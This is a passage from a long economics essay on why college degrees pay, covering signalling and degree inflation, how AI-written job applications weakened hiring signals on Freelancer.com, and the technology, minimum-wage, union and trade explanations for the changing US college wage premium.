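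These results conflict less than they seem. The Norwegian laws affected schoolchildren, while the American diploma effect comes from degrees. The American method also relies on people who worked before getting their last degree, and they may not be typical. It counts the whole jump in pay at graduation as signalling. Huntington-Klein (2018), in *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable*, doubts that data can ever settle the question. The evidence does support a rough ordering, in which a high school diploma certifies little and a bachelor's degree certifies a good deal. Any precise split between skill and signalling for college depends heavily on the researcher's assumptions.

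### Degree inflation and its partial reversal

If employers use degrees to sort people, they may ask for more education when graduates become plentiful, even if the work hasn't changed. The best-known American study of this degree inflation, *Dismissed by Degrees* (2017), by Joseph Fuller, Manjari Raman and colleagues at Harvard Business School, compared the education required in job postings with that of people already in the same jobs. In 2015, 67% of postings for production supervisors required a degree, but only 16% of working production supervisors had one. Many employers also reported that experienced people without degrees performed about as well as graduates.

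That gap counts against human capital theory but doesn't refute it. Some supervisors now run more complicated equipment than their predecessors did, and a job posting describes the person an employer would like, who may not be the person hired.

Degree requirements also vary by place, even after accounting for differences in job titles. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a large job site, compared American states as if they all had the same mix of titles. In November 2025, 22.4% of jobs in Washington, D.C. would have required at least a bachelor's degree, against 10.6% in Alaska. The same title can cover harder work in one place than another, but that probably doesn't explain a twofold gap. Employers in Washington can ask for degrees because so many local people have them.

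Indian colleges expanded quickly after 2004, and *Degrees of Devaluation* (2026) finds that this reduced the graduate wage premium. The decline looks like a sign that degrees became a weaker signal of ability, but the researchers think falling college quality is a likelier cause than weaker students, although they can't separate the two with wage data. If they are right, Indian employers were responding to a real decline in what colleges taught.

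Starting in the late 2010s, many American companies and state governments announced that they would drop degree requirements and hire for skills. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of job postings requiring a degree fell from 20.4% in January 2019 to 17.8% in January 2024, and that it fell in most kinds of work.

Hiring changed much less than job postings did. *Skills-Based Hiring* (2024), by Matt Sigelman, Joseph Fuller and Alex Martin, found that when large firms dropped the degree requirement for a job, the share of new hires without a degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. Because few jobs were affected, that came to fewer than one in 700 hires across the economy. Nearly half of the firms had changed their postings and little else. Hiring managers with many applicants can still prefer graduates, and they are unlikely to be criticized for hiring one.

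The decline in requirements has also stopped. The 19.3% that Lind quotes is from Indeed Hiring Lab for November 2025, and the share was 16.6% two years earlier. Most of that rise comes from changes in which jobs employers advertised. With the mix of job titles held constant, the share rose only from 18.5% in March 2024 to 18.6%, which is too little to show a return to degree inflation.

Lind's comparison of the 19.3% with the share of adults who have degrees fails for several reasons, quite apart from the fact that some graduates are retired or not working:

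- **Turnover:** Suppose an economy has 100 jobs, of which 40 need a degree. If people stay five years in those 40 jobs and two years in the other 60, employers advertise 8 graduate jobs and 30 others each year. Only 21% of postings would then need a degree, although 40% of jobs do.
- **Unstated requirements:** About 51% of postings list no educational requirement at all. Some of those are for doctors and pharmacists, since employers see no need to state the obvious.
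- **The lowest level counts:** Indeed classifies a posting by the least education it mentions. An employer who asks for a bachelor's degree but would accept an associate degree does not count towards the 19.3%.

National habits affect the figures too. Only 14% of British postings on Indeed mention education and only 5% require a degree, according to HRreview's *Only 14% of job postings mention education requirements*. Graduates make up far more than 5% of the people British employers hire, so employers must be choosing them without asking for a degree in the posting.

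### Licences, the legal gate

Licensing is the clearest form of closure, because the law bars unlicensed people from practising, whatever an employer thinks of them. A company can drop its own degree requirement, but it cannot hire an unlicensed surgeon. In many professions, the licence requires a particular degree.

Licences have become much more common in the United States. Fewer than 5% of workers needed one in the early 1950s. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger reported a share of 29% in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), based on a survey, although government surveys since then have found a little over a fifth. In Kleiner and Krueger's survey, licensed workers earned about 18% more than otherwise similar workers. Some of that gap may reflect training or ability that the survey did not measure, so it probably overstates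 how much the barrier alone raises pay.

The case for licensing is that customers often cannot judge quality until it is too late. Few patients could assess a surgeon, and a bad electrician can cause a fire that also destroys a neighbour's house. The case is weaker for hairdressers, whom many states also license. Governments sometimes reconsider which jobs need a licence. In 2004 Germany stopped requiring a master craftsman's certificate to run a business in 53 trades, but it restored the requirement for 12 of them in 2020.

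Licences also protect jobs from AI in a way that other credentials don't. If software let an untrained person draft a sound will or read a scan, employers who cared only about the result might hire that person, but where the work requires a licence, they would still need permission from a legislature or a professional board, whose members usually belong to the profession.

### When everyone can write a good application

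In Spence's example, education separates two groups of workers because it costs Group I twice as much as Group II. Suppose a new tool cuts the cost of *y* units of education to *y*/10 for everybody. If the employer still requires 1.5 units for a wage of 2, any worker can meet the requirement for 0.15 and keep 1.85, compared with the wage of 1 for workers who don't meet it. Group I workers will now get the education too. The employer, who has been paying 2 to workers who produce 2, now gets an average of 1.5 from them if the groups are equal in size, and will soon stop paying more than that.

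Raising the requirement doesn't help, because *y\** would have to be above 10 to keep Group I out and below 10 to attract Group II. The signal fails because both groups now face the same cost. If the tool had cut each group's cost to a tenth, leaving Group II's at half of Group I's, a requirement between 10 and 20 would still separate them.

People might keep meeting the old requirement even though employers learn nothing from it. If an employer pays 1.5 to those who meet it and 1 to those who don't, everyone will spend 0.15 to meet it. If capable and less capable workers are equal in number, both groups end up better off than before because they waste less on signalling. If capable workers are only a fifth of the population, they lose because their pay falls to about the average of 1.2.

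A degree still takes years of effort, because AI can write essays but can't shorten a four-year course or sit a supervised exam for a student. Most of the effort in a job application went into writing it, which AI can now do. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happened to applications on Freelancer.com, a site where people around the world bid for small jobs. They used data on about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, mostly worth between $30 and $250, and 2.7 million applications. Each application consisted of a price and a short written proposal.

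The researchers had a language model score how well proposals fitted the job, giving extra weight to signs that the worker had read the posting. They checked a sample of the scores against human readers and marked down proposals copied from the worker's earlier ones. They could also see how long workers spent on each application, about a minute and a half on average.

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a tailored proposal was a good sign of a worker's effort and likely success on the job. Workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better, and those who wrote better-tailored proposals were more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have understood this, since a proposal one standard deviation better (a clear but not extraordinary improvement) raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26.

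By 2024 that had fallen to about $15, and the quality of a proposal no longer predicted how well the job would go. Freelancer.com had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and workers who spent longer on them got lower scores. Scores varied more than before, but the variation no longer reflected effort.

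Galdin and Silbert then estimated who would get hired if written proposals carried no information. In their simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average pay falls by 5%. Better workers tend to charge more, and without a way to show they are worth it, they lose jobs to cheaper rivals. Employers end up about as well off as before, because lower prices make up for weaker workers.

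These widely quoted hiring effects come from a model of the market before ChatGPT with the signal removed, not from observed changes. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied millions of applications for programming and marketing jobs on the same site in the months after the letter-writing tool launched. They compared workers whose paid plans included the tool with everyone else. The tool improved tailoring most for people who had written the least tailored letters. Across the market, the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, but the researchers found no change in total hiring or in pay.

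The data end only five months after the launch, and total hiring could stay the same while the wrong people got the jobs. Still, the data show no fall in pay, which is a reason to treat the simulation as an estimate of how bad things could get. Freelance coding is also an unusual market, where strangers hire each other for a day or two, often without an interview.

Other experiments suggest similar but smaller effects. In research described by Columbia Business School, AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less skilled ones. *Labor market signals* (2026), a set of field experiments, found that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters without getting them more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that recruiters care little about.

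### What employers rely on instead

On Freelancer.com, employers came to rely more on track records. Cui and colleagues found that the link between getting a reply and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs on the site, grew 22% stronger. Galdin and Silbert similarly estimate that employers valued a reputation one standard deviation better as much as a price cut of about $28 before ChatGPT and $46 afterwards. Past work is hard to fake because other customers have already paid for it and rated it.

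This hurts beginners. A talented newcomer used to be able to get noticed by spending two minutes on a thoughtful proposal, but newcomers now have to compete on price or know someone.

Degrees might benefit from the same shift, since they are also hard to fake and a 22-year-old has little else to show, but there is little sign of this so far. Indeed Hiring Lab says degree requirements may have risen slightly because employers are using them to shortlist applicants in a crowded market, but it also suggests that the jobs may have changed. Employers can give degrees more weight without saying so in a posting, so the real shift could be larger. A degree's value also depends on how colleges test their students. If AI does the coursework and nobody supervises the exams, good grades will become as easy to produce as good letters, though graduates will still have shown that they could get admitted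 and finish.

Tests avoid the problem of experience, because a beginner can pass one. Galdin and Silbert recommend screening that applicants cannot game with AI, or short trial contracts that let employers judge people by their work, but neither they nor Cui and colleagues tested these ideas. AI agents can now complete many take-home exercises, so these have the same weakness as cover letters. A supervised test or a paid trial is more reliable but costs more. Few employers could afford to offer one to every applicant, so they would still need a cheap way to decide whom to invite, and checking for a degree is one of the cheapest.

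## Did technology raise graduates' pay and remove middle-wage jobs?

Skill and signalling both help explain why a degree pays, but they don't explain why the college wage premium roughly doubled between 1979 and 2013. Economists most often attribute the increase to technology. On this view, computers made graduates more useful to employers and took over much of the work that other people used to do for middle wages.

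Technology was partly responsible for both changes. Employers' demand for graduates grew throughout the last century, and computers took over much clerical and factory work. But the pay gap between graduates and other workers widened after 1980 mainly because the supply of graduates began to grow more slowly. A falling minimum wage, weaker unions and Chinese imports also hurt workers without degrees, often at times or in places where computers don't explain the damage well. Most of the research uses American data, though European studies find similar changes in the mix of jobs.

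### A price set by supply and demand

In the 1970s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described a race between education, which supplies skilled workers, and technology, which increases the demand for them. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, turned this idea into the model that most later researchers have either used or argued with. It divides workers into two groups, graduates and everyone else, who together produce the economy's output, Q:

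Q = [α(aS)^ρ + (1 − α)(bU)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

S is the amount of work graduates do, and U is the amount everyone else does. People with some college but no degree count partly in each group. The terms a and b measure how productive technology makes the two groups, α is the share of the economy's work activities that goes to graduates, and ρ measures how easily one group can replace the other.

Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). This is roughly the percentage by which employers increase their ratio of graduates to other workers when graduates' relative pay falls by 1%. If σ were zero, employers would need the two groups in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. If σ were infinite, the groups would be interchangeable, and an increase in the number of graduates would not affect relative pay.

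Suppose employers pay each group what an extra hour of its work adds to output. Dividing one wage by the other and taking logs then gives the college wage premium:

ln(graduate wage ÷ other wage) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(S/U)]

D is the demand for graduates relative to other workers, and equals σ ln(α/(1 − α)) + (σ − 1) ln(a/b). Skill-biased technological change is a rise in D that comes from technology. Technology can shift work towards graduates, which raises α, or make graduates more productive, which raises a. A rise in a increases D only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, better tools let employers use fewer graduates, and the premium falls.

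For example, suppose σ is 1.4 and graduates earn 82% more than other workers, a premium of 60 log points. If the relative supply of graduates rises by 10 log points and demand stays the same, the premium falls by 10 ÷ 1.4, or about 7 log points, to 70%. If demand also rises by 10 log points, the premium doesn't change. If demand rises by 20, the premium rises by about 7 log points, to 96%.

Katz and Murphy fitted the equation to 25 annual government surveys covering about 1.4 million workers. They assumed that demand grew at a steady rate, and got this result:

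premium = −0.709 × ln(S/U) + 0.033 × years + constant

The first number implies an elasticity of about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.709). The second means that growing demand alone would have raised the premium by 3.3 log points a year, so the relative supply of graduates had to grow by about 4.7 log points a year to hold it steady. The premium fell in the 1970s, when supply grew unusually fast, and rose sharply in the 1980s, when supply growth slowed. The swings were largest for young people. Among workers with up to five years of experience, graduates earned 61% more than high school graduates in 1969, 44% more in 1979 and 82% more in 1987.

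The premium might instead have moved because colleges were admitting different kinds of people. Katz and Murphy checked this by following the same age groups over time, since the mix of ability within each group should stay much the same. The premium rose and fell within these groups too, so the market price of graduates' work had probably changed.

More seriously, nobody observes demand directly. D is whatever the premium and the supply of graduates leave unexplained. Katz and Murphy were wary of estimating σ from only 25 years of data, and they showed how much the inferred path of demand depends on it. If σ is 0.5, demand for graduates grew fairly steadily, but if σ is 4, demand growth must have slowed sharply in the 1970s and then boomed in the 1980s.

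They credited technology mainly because most of the shift towards graduates happened within narrowly defined kinds of work. If the economy had just moved from steelmaking to banking, each industry could have kept its old mix of staff. Instead, employers hired a larger share of graduates for similar work even as graduates became more expensive, so something must have made graduates more valuable to them.

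More direct evidence comes from Norway, which extended broadband to different areas at different times. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad, 2015) uses this staggered rollout to compare firms that could get broadband with firms that could not yet. Broadband made skilled workers more productive and better paid, and it replaced less-skilled workers in routine tasks.

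### The race since 1914

Goldin and Katz, in *The Race between Education and Technology*, used the same approach to explain American pay from 1890 onward. In the early twentieth century, few young Americans could go to high school, and office clerks earned far more than production workers. From about 1910, towns across the country opened public high schools. By 1940 the typical young person was finishing high school, and the extra pay for doing so had fallen substantially.

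College expanded next. Americans born in 1876 had an average of 7.3 years of schooling by age 30, and those born in 1951 had 13.2. Until then, each generation got about two years more schooling than its parents. Progress then nearly stopped, and Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, calculates that people born in 1993 had only 1.1 years more schooling than those born in 1951.

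In *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (2020), Autor, Goldin and Katz used an elasticity of 1.62 to estimate how fast supply and demand had grown in each period. The table shows average annual changes in log points.

| Period | College wage premium | Relative supply of graduates | Implied relative demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | −0.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 1939–1959 | −0.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
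| 1959–1979 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 1979–1999 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 1999–2017 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Demand for graduates grew in every period, including long before computers. The biggest change around 1980 was that the supply of graduates began to grow more slowly. Comparing the four decades before 1979 with the four after, Autor, Goldin and Katz attribute 62% of the faster growth in graduates' pay premium to this slowdown and 38% to faster growth in demand. In slides for his 2025 talk, Katz attributes about three-quarters to supply and one-quarter to demand.

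The number of graduates kept rising after 1980, but more slowly than demand. This is a problem for Lind's claim that there were never enough professional jobs for them. If colleges had already been producing far too many graduates in the 1980s and 1990s, employers should not have had to keep raising their pay relative to everyone else's. Lind's claim fits the years after 2000 better, when demand grew only slightly faster than supply.

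The model fits badly in three periods. The premium fell more in the 1940s than the model predicts, kept falling in the late 1970s when the model predicts a rise, and then rose more sharply than predicted in the early 1980s. Autor, Goldin and Katz attribute the first two mismatches largely to unions, government pressure on wages and a higher minimum wage.

### Three-quarters of the growth in inequality, then a third

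The college wage premium is only one part of wage inequality. Katz estimates that rising returns to education explain 75% of the growth in American wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but only 33% from 2000 to 2023.

The method comes from his earlier work with Autor and Goldin. They first estimated how much an extra year of education added to hourly pay at different dates. A year of college added about 8 log points in 1980, 13 in 2000 and 14 in 2017. A year of postgraduate study added 7, 13 and 18 over the same years. They then recalculated everyone's 1980 wages as if education had paid as well as it did in 2000, and measured how much more unequal wages became. They also did the reverse, recalculating 2000 wages with the 1980 returns to education, and averaged the two results.

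This is an accounting exercise, so it can't show why education came to pay more. New technology, a shortage of graduates and weaker unions would all show up as higher returns to education.

Since 2000, inequality has grown mostly among graduates. Autor, Goldin and Katz found almost no change in inequality among workers without degrees. This helps explain how the college premium can be high while Scheiber's graduates are disappointed. The two-group model doesn't capture differences among graduates, because it puts a corporate lawyer and a graduate who answers phones in the same group.

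### Why the model needed amending

The model also does a poor job of explaining why some workers' pay fell. Among men with only a high school diploma and up to five years of experience, real weekly wages dropped by about 18% between 1979 and 1987, according to Katz and Murphy. If technology only makes graduates more productive, everyone's pay should rise. Workers without degrees become scarcer relative to what graduates can do, so an extra hour of their work is worth more. Their pay can fall only if they lose some of their work to graduates or machines. The model allows for that through α, but cannot explain why α changes.

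Another puzzle is that growth in demand for graduates appears to have slowed in the early 1990s, just as computers were spreading through offices. A model with two groups also has no middle, so it could not describe what many economists by then thought was happening, which was that jobs were growing at the top and bottom and declining in between.

These problems led economists to look at what computers do. Autor, Levy and Murnane pointed out in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) that finding more graduates in firms with more computers doesn't explain why the two go together. They argued that programmers could write instructions for some tasks but not for others. They sorted tasks by whether they were routine and by whether they mainly involved information or physical work.

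| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Record-keeping, calculation, simple customer service. Computers replace workers. | Legal writing, medical diagnosis, managing people. Computers make workers more productive. |
| **Physical** | Repetitive assembly, sorting. Computer-controlled machines replace workers. | Cleaning, driving a truck. Computers make little difference. |

In their model, computers are perfect substitutes for people in routine tasks, while routine and non-routine tasks each make the other more valuable. Routine work therefore can't keep paying more than it costs to have a computer do it. Suppose output is the square root of routine work times non-routine work, and cheap computers quadruple routine work. An extra unit of routine work is then worth half as much as before, and an extra unit of non-routine work is worth twice as much. A lawyer who can search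 every past case in seconds gets more done, but the clerk who used to do the searching has to compete with the software.

Earlier machines increased the demand for clerks, because the large firms of the nineteenth century needed many more people to keep their records. Computers increased the amount of record-keeping again, but computers could also do the work.

Autor, Levy and Murnane tested the idea by combining census data for 1960 to 1998 with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government directory in which examiners had rated what each job involved. From the 1970s, Americans did less routine work and more work that involved analysis or dealing with people. The change was fastest in the industries that bought the most computers, and barely visible in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. It also happened among workers with the same level of education, so the rise in college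 attendance cannot be the main cause.

The tasks within jobs also changed, even when the job titles stayed the same. In 1976 the government's careers handbook described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000 it described many of them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. In occupations that computerised quickly, routine information work declined and analysis increased, though routine physical work did not show the same pattern.

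The researchers estimate that changes in tasks can explain about 60% of the growth in relative demand for graduates from 1970 to 1998. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations. They call the calculation illustrative because firms often reorganise work and buy computers at the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused the other.

Their examples of tasks that computers could not do include driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque, both of which machines can now do. Katz explains that older software needed explicit instructions, whereas machine learning derives them from examples. The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks therefore explains the period from about 1970 to 2015 much better than it predicts the effects of AI.

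### Did middle-wage jobs disappear?

Routine jobs tended to pay middling wages. Bookkeepers, machine operators and secretaries earned more than cleaners and carers, whose work computers could not do. They earned less than managers and professionals, whom computers helped. If computers replaced routine workers, employment should have shifted towards both ends of the pay scale. Economists call this job polarisation, a term from Maarten Goos and Alan Manning's 2007 study of Britain, *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*.

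In *Explaining Job Polarization* (2014), Goos, Manning and Anna Salomons found the same pattern in 16 western European countries. Between 1993 and 2010, middle-paid occupations' share of employment fell by about nine percentage points, while the share of the best-paid occupations rose by nearly six and that of the worst-paid by nearly four. They concluded that automating routine work contributed much more to this shift than moving jobs abroad did.

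Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn dispute that the United States followed this pattern. In *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?* (2019), they sorted workers by their own inflation-adjusted hourly pay instead of their occupation's average pay. After 1973, the share of workers earning middle wages fell, but the share earning high wages rose strongly and the share earning low wages fell slightly. They also argue that some of the apparent growth in low-wage occupations came from changes in how the government classified jobs.

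Both kinds of evidence can be right, because many middling occupations shrank while pay within other occupations changed. The American result resembles Pew's finding that more households moved up out of the middle class than down. So technology may well have removed many middle-wage jobs without pushing most of the workforce into low pay.

However, the people who moved up were often not the ones whose jobs had disappeared. The workforce as a whole became better educated, and women's pay rose. A man who left school at 18 expecting to work in a factory could still end up much worse off than his father, even though the average worker did better.

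### How much did automation cut pay?

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) tried to measure these losses directly. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born abroad, and followed each group's pay from 1980 to 2016.

For each group they estimated how much of its work machines had taken over, in three steps:

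1. They measured how far the share of income going to workers had fallen in each industry, and how much of that fall was linked to robots, specialised software and other automated machinery.
2. They worked out how much each group had relied on routine jobs in those industries in 1980.
3. They combined the two. If automation took over a fifth of the work in car-making, and a group earned 40% of its pay from the kinds of car-making jobs at risk, the group lost roughly 8% of its work.

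Groups that lost more work to machines also saw their pay fall relative to other groups. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this loss of work explains between 50% and 70% of the changes in the American wage structure over the period. The original skill-biased explanation was that technology made graduates more productive, but in their account graduates pulled ahead largely because machines took work from other people.

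What Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation helps to explain why automation disrupted so much work but brought little growth. When a machine does a job only slightly more cheaply than a person, the firm saves very little, but the person still loses the work.

The 50–70% figure covers only differences in average pay between groups, and most inequality is within groups. In Katz and Murphy's data, sex, education and experience together accounted for only about a third of the differences in pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo's study compares groups rather than running an experiment, so anything else that hurt the same workers could inflate the estimate. They tested for several such causes, including imports, weaker unions and the growing market power of large firms, and found that automation still explained most of the pattern. That makes theirs the best single estimate of automation's effect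 on relative pay, but the exact share depends on how well the fall in workers' share of income measures automation.

### Card and DiNardo on timing

David Card and John DiNardo (2002), in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, argued that the timing of the rise in wage inequality does not fit the theory that computers caused it. Inequality grew fastest in the early 1980s, when few people used a computer at work, and levelled off in the 1990s, even though computers were becoming far more powerful and common.

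They also pointed to two changes in pay that would be hard to explain if computers simply favoured skill. Women's pay rose by about 8% relative to men's between 1979 and 1987, according to Katz and Murphy. The college premium also grew much more for young workers than for older ones.

The slowdown in the supply of graduates explains the rise in the college wage premium well. In *Can Falling Supply Explain the Rising Return to College for Younger Men?* (2001), David Card and Thomas Lemieux found that in the United States, Britain and Canada, the premium rose mainly for the generations in which college attendance had stopped growing quickly. Older graduates had joined the labour market when graduates were becoming more common each year, and their premium changed little.

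Card and DiNardo's objection about timing has weakened a little since 2002. By Autor, Goldin and Katz's measure, wage inequality grew about as fast from 2000 to 2017 as from 1980 to 2000, so it did not level off permanently. But the recent growth was mostly among graduates, which the original theory does not explain either. The objection is still a strong argument against the idea that computers caused the jump in inequality in the early 1980s.

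### The minimum wage

Congress left the federal minimum wage unchanged for most of the 1980s, and inflation reduced its real value by 27% between 1979 and 1989. Vogel (2023), in *The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage*, added the minimum wage to Katz and Murphy's equation. He estimates that the minimum wage's decline in real value explains about a third of the rise in the college premium over the decade, and that slower growth in the supply of graduates explains about half.

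A third is surprisingly large, because few people earn exactly the minimum wage. Vogel argues that the minimum wage also affects what people earn later. A worker who starts at the minimum uses that wage as a fallback when bargaining with the next employer, and each new wage becomes the fallback for the job after it, so a lower starting wage can hold down pay for years. In state-level data, a change in the minimum wage at first affected only the lowest-paid workers, but its effect on the college premium roughly tripled over time.

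Many states later raised their own minimum wages, which slowed the growth of graduates' pay premium. Once Vogel accounts for this, the apparent slowdown in demand for graduates in the 1990s becomes much smaller or disappears.

Autor, Katz and Melissa Kearney ran a similar analysis in 2008 and concluded that the minimum wage made little difference to the supply-and-demand explanation. Vogel replies that their result depended on how they modelled the long-run trend in demand. The published version of his paper, Vogel (2025), is more cautious than the early draft. It finds that minimum wages help to explain the fall in less-educated workers' real pay in the 1980s and "play a role" in the college premium.

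The minimum wage is a good explanation for what happened to the pay of low-paid workers in the 1980s, especially women, who were more likely to earn close to it. But it cannot explain why the pay gap between people with postgraduate degrees and other graduates widened.

### Unions

Unions tend to raise pay at the bottom and middle more than at the top. They can also raise pay at non-union firms, because employers match union rates to keep staff or to discourage them from organising. *A college degree is not the solution to U.S. wage inequality*, published by the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, criticises the theory of a race between education and technology for leaving out unions and the balance of power between workers and employers.

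Between 1973 and 2007, private-sector union membership in the United States fell from 34% to 8% among men and from 16% to 6% among women. In *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2011), Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld attribute about a third of the growth in wage inequality among men, and about a fifth among women, to this decline. To include the effect of unions on non-members, they compared pay in regions and industries with stronger and weaker unions.

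These shares could be too high, because unions declined partly for the same reasons that pay did. For example, when a steelworks closed because of imports or new machinery, both union membership and pay could fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo, who compared groups of workers instead of regions, found only a small role for unions.

Unions explain mid-century changes in pay inequality better than technology does. In the 1940s, when unions were strong and the wartime government controlled wages, pay differences shrank much faster than the growth in schooling can explain. The decline of unions also helps explain why men without degrees lost so much ground after 1980, but it explains little of the growing inequality among graduates, most of whom were never in a private-sector union.

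### Imports

Imports can lower factory workers' pay, as robots can, but in the 1980s there were too few imports to explain much of the change in pay. Katz and Murphy calculated how many jobs each group of workers lost or gained through trade in manufactured goods. Before 1979 the effect was under 1% of employment for every group. From 1979 to 1985, when the United States ran large trade deficits, trade reduced demand for women who had not finished high school by 2–4% in total, and for men with the same level of schooling by around 1%. Over the same period, demand for graduates relative to other workers grew by roughly 4% a year.

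Chinese imports had a much larger effect. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 local areas of the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some, such as furniture-making towns in the South, specialised in goods that China was beginning to export. American demand for a product could affect both imports and local jobs, so the study used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the rise in imports that came from China's own growth. Employment and pay fell in the areas facing the most competition. Imports from China explained about a quarter of the national decline in manufacturing jobs.

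*Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), a later paper by the same researchers, found that trade and computers affected different places. Areas exposed to Chinese imports lost jobs overall, especially in manufacturing and among people without degrees. Areas with a lot of routine work did not lose jobs overall, but employment shifted from the middle of the pay scale towards the top and bottom.

This is some of the clearest evidence that both imports and computers removed middle-wage jobs. Chinese imports explain the collapse of particular factory towns after 2000, but they displaced few American secretaries. Computers explain the slower loss of clerical and production jobs across the whole country.

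### Can the causes be added up?

These shares can't be added together because they are shares of different things. Vogel's third is a share of the rise in the college premium in the 1980s. Western and Rosenfeld's third is a share of the growth in inequality among all men over 34 years. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 50–70% refers to average pay across 500 groups. The causes also overlap. When a unionised car plant installs robots, one study may count the lost pay as an effect of automation and another as an effect of weaker unions.

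Comparing countries is another way to separate the effects of technology from those of minimum wages and unions, since firms throughout the rich world bought much the same computers. Card, Francis Kramarz and Lemieux (1999) studied the United States, Canada and France in the 1980s in *Changes in the Relative Structure of Wages and Employment*. The relative pay of less-skilled workers fell in the United States, fell less in Canada and did not fall in France, where the minimum wage was high and unions negotiated pay for most workers.

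If technology had made those French workers less valuable and the law had kept their pay up, employers should have hired fewer of them. The researchers found little sign that employment of less-skilled workers fared worse in France than in North America. Computers may have put pressure on the same kinds of workers everywhere, but how much pay they lost also depended on how each country set wages.

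## Has the college wage premium begun to fall?

The college wage premium has probably begun to fall in the United States. It stopped growing between 2000 and 2015, depending on the measure, and in hourly pay data it fell from about 87% in 2022 to about 78% in 2026. Graduates still earn far more than other workers.

AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the recent drop in the college wage premium. The premium stalled long before ChatGPT came out, and the economists who measured the drop attribute only about 28% of it to AI. They also warn that the link may not be causal.

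### Three measures of the premium

Economists get different figures for the premium partly because they compare different groups. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) compares people whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree with people who stopped at high school. The Cleveland Fed's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak, 2025) compares everyone who has at least a bachelor's degree with everyone who doesn't. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín used the same broader groups but looked at hourly pay, according to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026).

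| Estimate | Graduates | Compared with | Pay | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali and colleagues | Bachelor's only | High school only | Weekly, full-time | Between 67% and 80% since about 2000; 75% in 2023 |
| Cline and Kaymak | Bachelor's or higher | Everyone else | Weekly, full-time | Over 100% around 2000; about 90% in 2022 |
| Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, in The College Investor | Bachelor's or higher | Everyone else | Hourly | 51% in 1979; 87% in 2022; 78% in 2026 |

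The broader groups tend to give a higher premium because they include doctors and lawyers among college graduates and people who never finished high school among non-graduates. The three series peak at different times, but none shows the steady growth of the 1980s and 1990s continuing. Katz finds that the premium has been flat since 2015.

Researchers disagree about how the college wage premium changed just after the pandemic. Bengali and colleagues found that it rose slightly up to 2023, but researchers using hourly pay found that less-educated workers were catching up. The drop since 2022 would be more certain if it also showed up in weekly pay.

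In April 2023 the Census Bureau changed how it records very high wages, which raised the figures for top earners even if their pay had stayed the same. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) warn in *Practice Makes Perfect* that this can inflate the measured premium in the jobs most exposed to AI, which would tend to hide a fall.

### Why the premium stopped growing

The number of graduates kept growing after 2000. In the supply-and-demand model, that holds the premium down unless demand for graduates grows as fast. Bengali and colleagues conclude that slower growth in demand was the main reason for the stall. When they fitted the model to data for 1961 to 1996 and extended it to 2023, it predicted a 2023 premium about 25 log points too high. From 1961 to 1996, growing demand alone would have raised the premium by about 2 log points a year. After 1996 that fell to about 0.5, and from around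 2010 changes in demand began to lower the premium.

They also find that employers can now substitute more easily between graduates and other workers. The elasticity of substitution rose from about 2.5 in the early period to about 6 in the later one. A rise of 10 log points in the relative supply of graduates used to cut the premium by about 4 log points and now cuts it by less than 2. This makes a glut of graduates a less convincing explanation for the stall.

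The weakness of this explanation is that Bengali and colleagues let demand follow a curve over time, and a flexible enough curve can fit almost any history. Their preferred model even implies that, by the end of the period, extra graduates raise the premium, a result they don't take at face value. Job advertisements offer some separate support for the explanation, because the number specifying a degree has fallen since 2010 relative to the number specifying a high school diploma.

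Cline and Kaymak think that graduates and other workers have always been easier to substitute for each other than most economists assumed. Since the 1960s, the supply of graduates' work has risen from about 20% of other workers' to about 100%, yet graduates' relative pay has gone up. If the elasticity of substitution between the two groups were 1.5, a common assumption, graduates would have had to become 48 times as productive relative to other workers, so a graduate who could do the work of two non-graduates in the 1960s could now do the work of 96. With an elasticity of 5, their relative productivity would only have had to double, and would have stopped growing around 2000.

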